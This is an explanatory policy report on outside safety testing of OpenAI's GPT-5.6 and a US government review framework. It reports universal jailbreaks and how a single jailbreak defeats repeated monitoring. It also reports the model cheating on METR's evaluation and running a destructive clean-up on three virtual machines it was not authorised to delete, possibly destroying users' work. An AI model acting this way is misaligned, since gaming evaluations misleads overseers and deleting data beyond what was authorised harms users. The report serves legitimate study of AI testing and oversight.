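Outside testing had begun well before the government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes work by four private red teams, which had access from 3 June, and by three named organisations.

| Tester | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Four private red teams | Ways around the safeguards | OpenAI fixed everything they reported before the public launch |
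| UK AI Security Institute | Ways around the safeguards | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |
| UK AI Security Institute | Sabotage of AI safety research | No confirmed cases unless sabotage had already begun |
| METR | How long a software task the model can complete | Too much cheating for a reliable measurement |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | No evidence of substantially higher risk than with earlier models |

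METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. This gave OpenAI influence over what the public learned, although the post still included an unflattering finding about cheating.

A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. This matters because OpenAI's defence relies on attackers having to get past it many times. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitoring caught about 81% of the cybersecurity cases it should have caught. Suppose it misses a fifth of harmful steps and an attack takes ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. But a universal jailbreak that gets the first step past the monitor will probably work for the other nine, so the chance could be close to 1 in 5.

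The UK institute often developed its jailbreaks within hours. It had access to information that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had Sol write the last answer. From the results, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some apparent changes may be due to chance. It judged the increase in sexual content too small to affect the release.

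As a programming assistant, Sol was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to take drastic steps that users had not asked for. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When it could not find them, it ran the clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI reported that such behaviour was still rare and released the model with advice to supervise it on long programming tasks.

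### Thirteen days between the preview and the public release

The Commerce Department approved the public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI released all three models on 9 July. Although the order forbids using its framework to require a licence, in this case the launch depended in practice on the department's approval.

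The model itself probably did not change during the preview, since METR mentioned access to the "final checkpoint", meaning the finished version, in its post of 26 June. But OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that partners and expert organisations had helped strengthen the safeguards during the preview.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the government's request produced. OpenAI reports that the success rate of its best automated jailbreak fell from 10% to 0% after it added protections, but does not say when. By 26 June the company had already spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching for such attacks, and the private red teams had been working for three weeks. Much of the testing would therefore have happened anyway. The request may still have helped by giving OpenAI time to act on the results before millions of people had access.

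OpenAI also reported that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of previous models, but this comparison does not measure what changed during the preview. Testers could have isolated the effect of those 13 days by trying the same new attacks on the 26 June and 9 July versions of the safeguards.

The 13-day delay gave defenders little time to repair software. Open-source maintainers had patched flaws reported by Anthropic at a rate of 3.2 a day, which would amount to about 40 patches over the delay. Time for testing is therefore a better justification for this delay than time for patching.

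### The framework finalised in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. However, it did invite AI companies to review the document, according to *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported.

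| Question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| What does the government test? | Hacking ability |
| Who decides whether a model is covered? | The director of the NSA |
| How long can the review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Must companies take part? | No |
| What score makes a model a covered one? | Classified |
| Who qualifies as a trusted partner? | No published criteria |

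In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller companies and open-source developers when they previewed it. A large laboratory that knows the rules can prepare for the tests and schedule its launch around them, while a small one has to guess what the rules are.

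Leaving out open-source developers is also a mistake on security grounds, because they cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

### Testing by the UK

The US government's wish to review new models first caused a dispute over the UK's AI Security Institute. On 25 September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had examined them. The reason quoted was "Because they're American companies".

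The administration then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again share models with the institute before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

A government might reasonably want to know what a model can do before a foreign agency, even an ally's, gets it. But a delay could have made the launch less safe. The institute's work on GPT-5.6 led OpenAI to fix several jailbreaks before the launch. If the institute had had to wait for a 30-day US review, it might have found them only after the public had access, unless the private red teams had found them first.

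### Informal licensing

The order describes a voluntary process, but Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, called the use of existing legal powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this informal system had no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. Without published criteria, officials could favour one company over another, and the loser would have no way to appeal.

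Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the government applied the same standard to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic wrote in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, yet the government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. A month later the government approved GPT-5.6, even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for it in every round of testing. There may have been good reasons for the difference. OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks reported to it, the testers may have had different levels of access, and Fable 5 may have been more dangerous once someone got past its safeguards.

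The government has some reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, attackers could learn from them, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. These concerns do not apply to the criteria for choosing partners, the number of applicants rejected or the deadline for a decision. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified US test with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems by risk are public.

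The voluntary approach also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Engadget, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the government early access before the order, but Meta was not. The research service adds that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for spies.

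The two companies disagreed about what should replace the improvised process. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent procedure based on technical facts. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" under the executive order and did not want government control over access to be the default. Anthropic's proposal would give the state more formal power but would also better protect companies from arbitrary use of that power.

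### Putting the decisions on firmer evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two reforms. One concerns the NSA director's power to decide, with no outside check, both where the threshold lies and whether a model exceeds it. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant expertise, and do not depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

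Under the other reform, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work they do. A water company could then see why it had or had not qualified.

The research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, since the Defense Department sponsors several of them. They could catch a technical error by the NSA but might be reluctant to challenge a decision made for political reasons. The extra step would also take time, although the federation considers the delay manageable.

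Assessors could improve the evidence by estimating how many jailbreaks nobody has found. Suppose that two red teams work separately. The first finds *a* universal jailbreaks, the second finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same. The second team has found a share *c*/*a* of the first team's jailbreaks. If it is equally good at finding the rest, the estimated total is:

*N* = *ab*/*c*

If one team found 12 jailbreaks and the other found 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total would be 30. The teams would have found 18 between them, leaving about 12 unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones first. It can also be hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Even so, officials could take a small overlap as a warning that many jailbreaks would remain after every reported one was fixed. They could also set a limit on the estimate in advance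 and delay a release that exceeded it.

### The social effects outside the review

The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, which leaves out even some other security risks. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, but a future model that was skilled in biology and poor at hacking would fall below the government's threshold.

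Effects on work, education and discrimination are further outside the review. In its launch announcement, OpenAI advertised Sol's record score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. Neither the order nor the preview's terms made the release depend on possible effects on people who work in those fields. OpenAI's own testing was broader than the government's and included medical questions and simulated conversations with users in distress, but it also concentrated on the model's answers and actions. By comparison, Canada's federal departments must consider effects on people's rights and income before they automate a decision about benefits.

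The choice of agencies reflects this focus. The order gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and does not mention the Education or Labor Departments. It says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might receive AI tools to defend themselves, but gives them no part in judging the models. Banks may have some indirect influence through the Treasury. Universities have no new duties under the order, as EDUCAUSE points out, and no role in the review.

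Adding these subjects to a 30-day security review would probably achieve little, because a month is too short to observe changes in hiring or learning. Officials could instead ask developers to state which occupations and age groups they expect a model to affect most, and to give independent researchers data on its use after release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill cited by the Congressional Research Service, would go further by requiring an evaluation of certain AI models before deployment.
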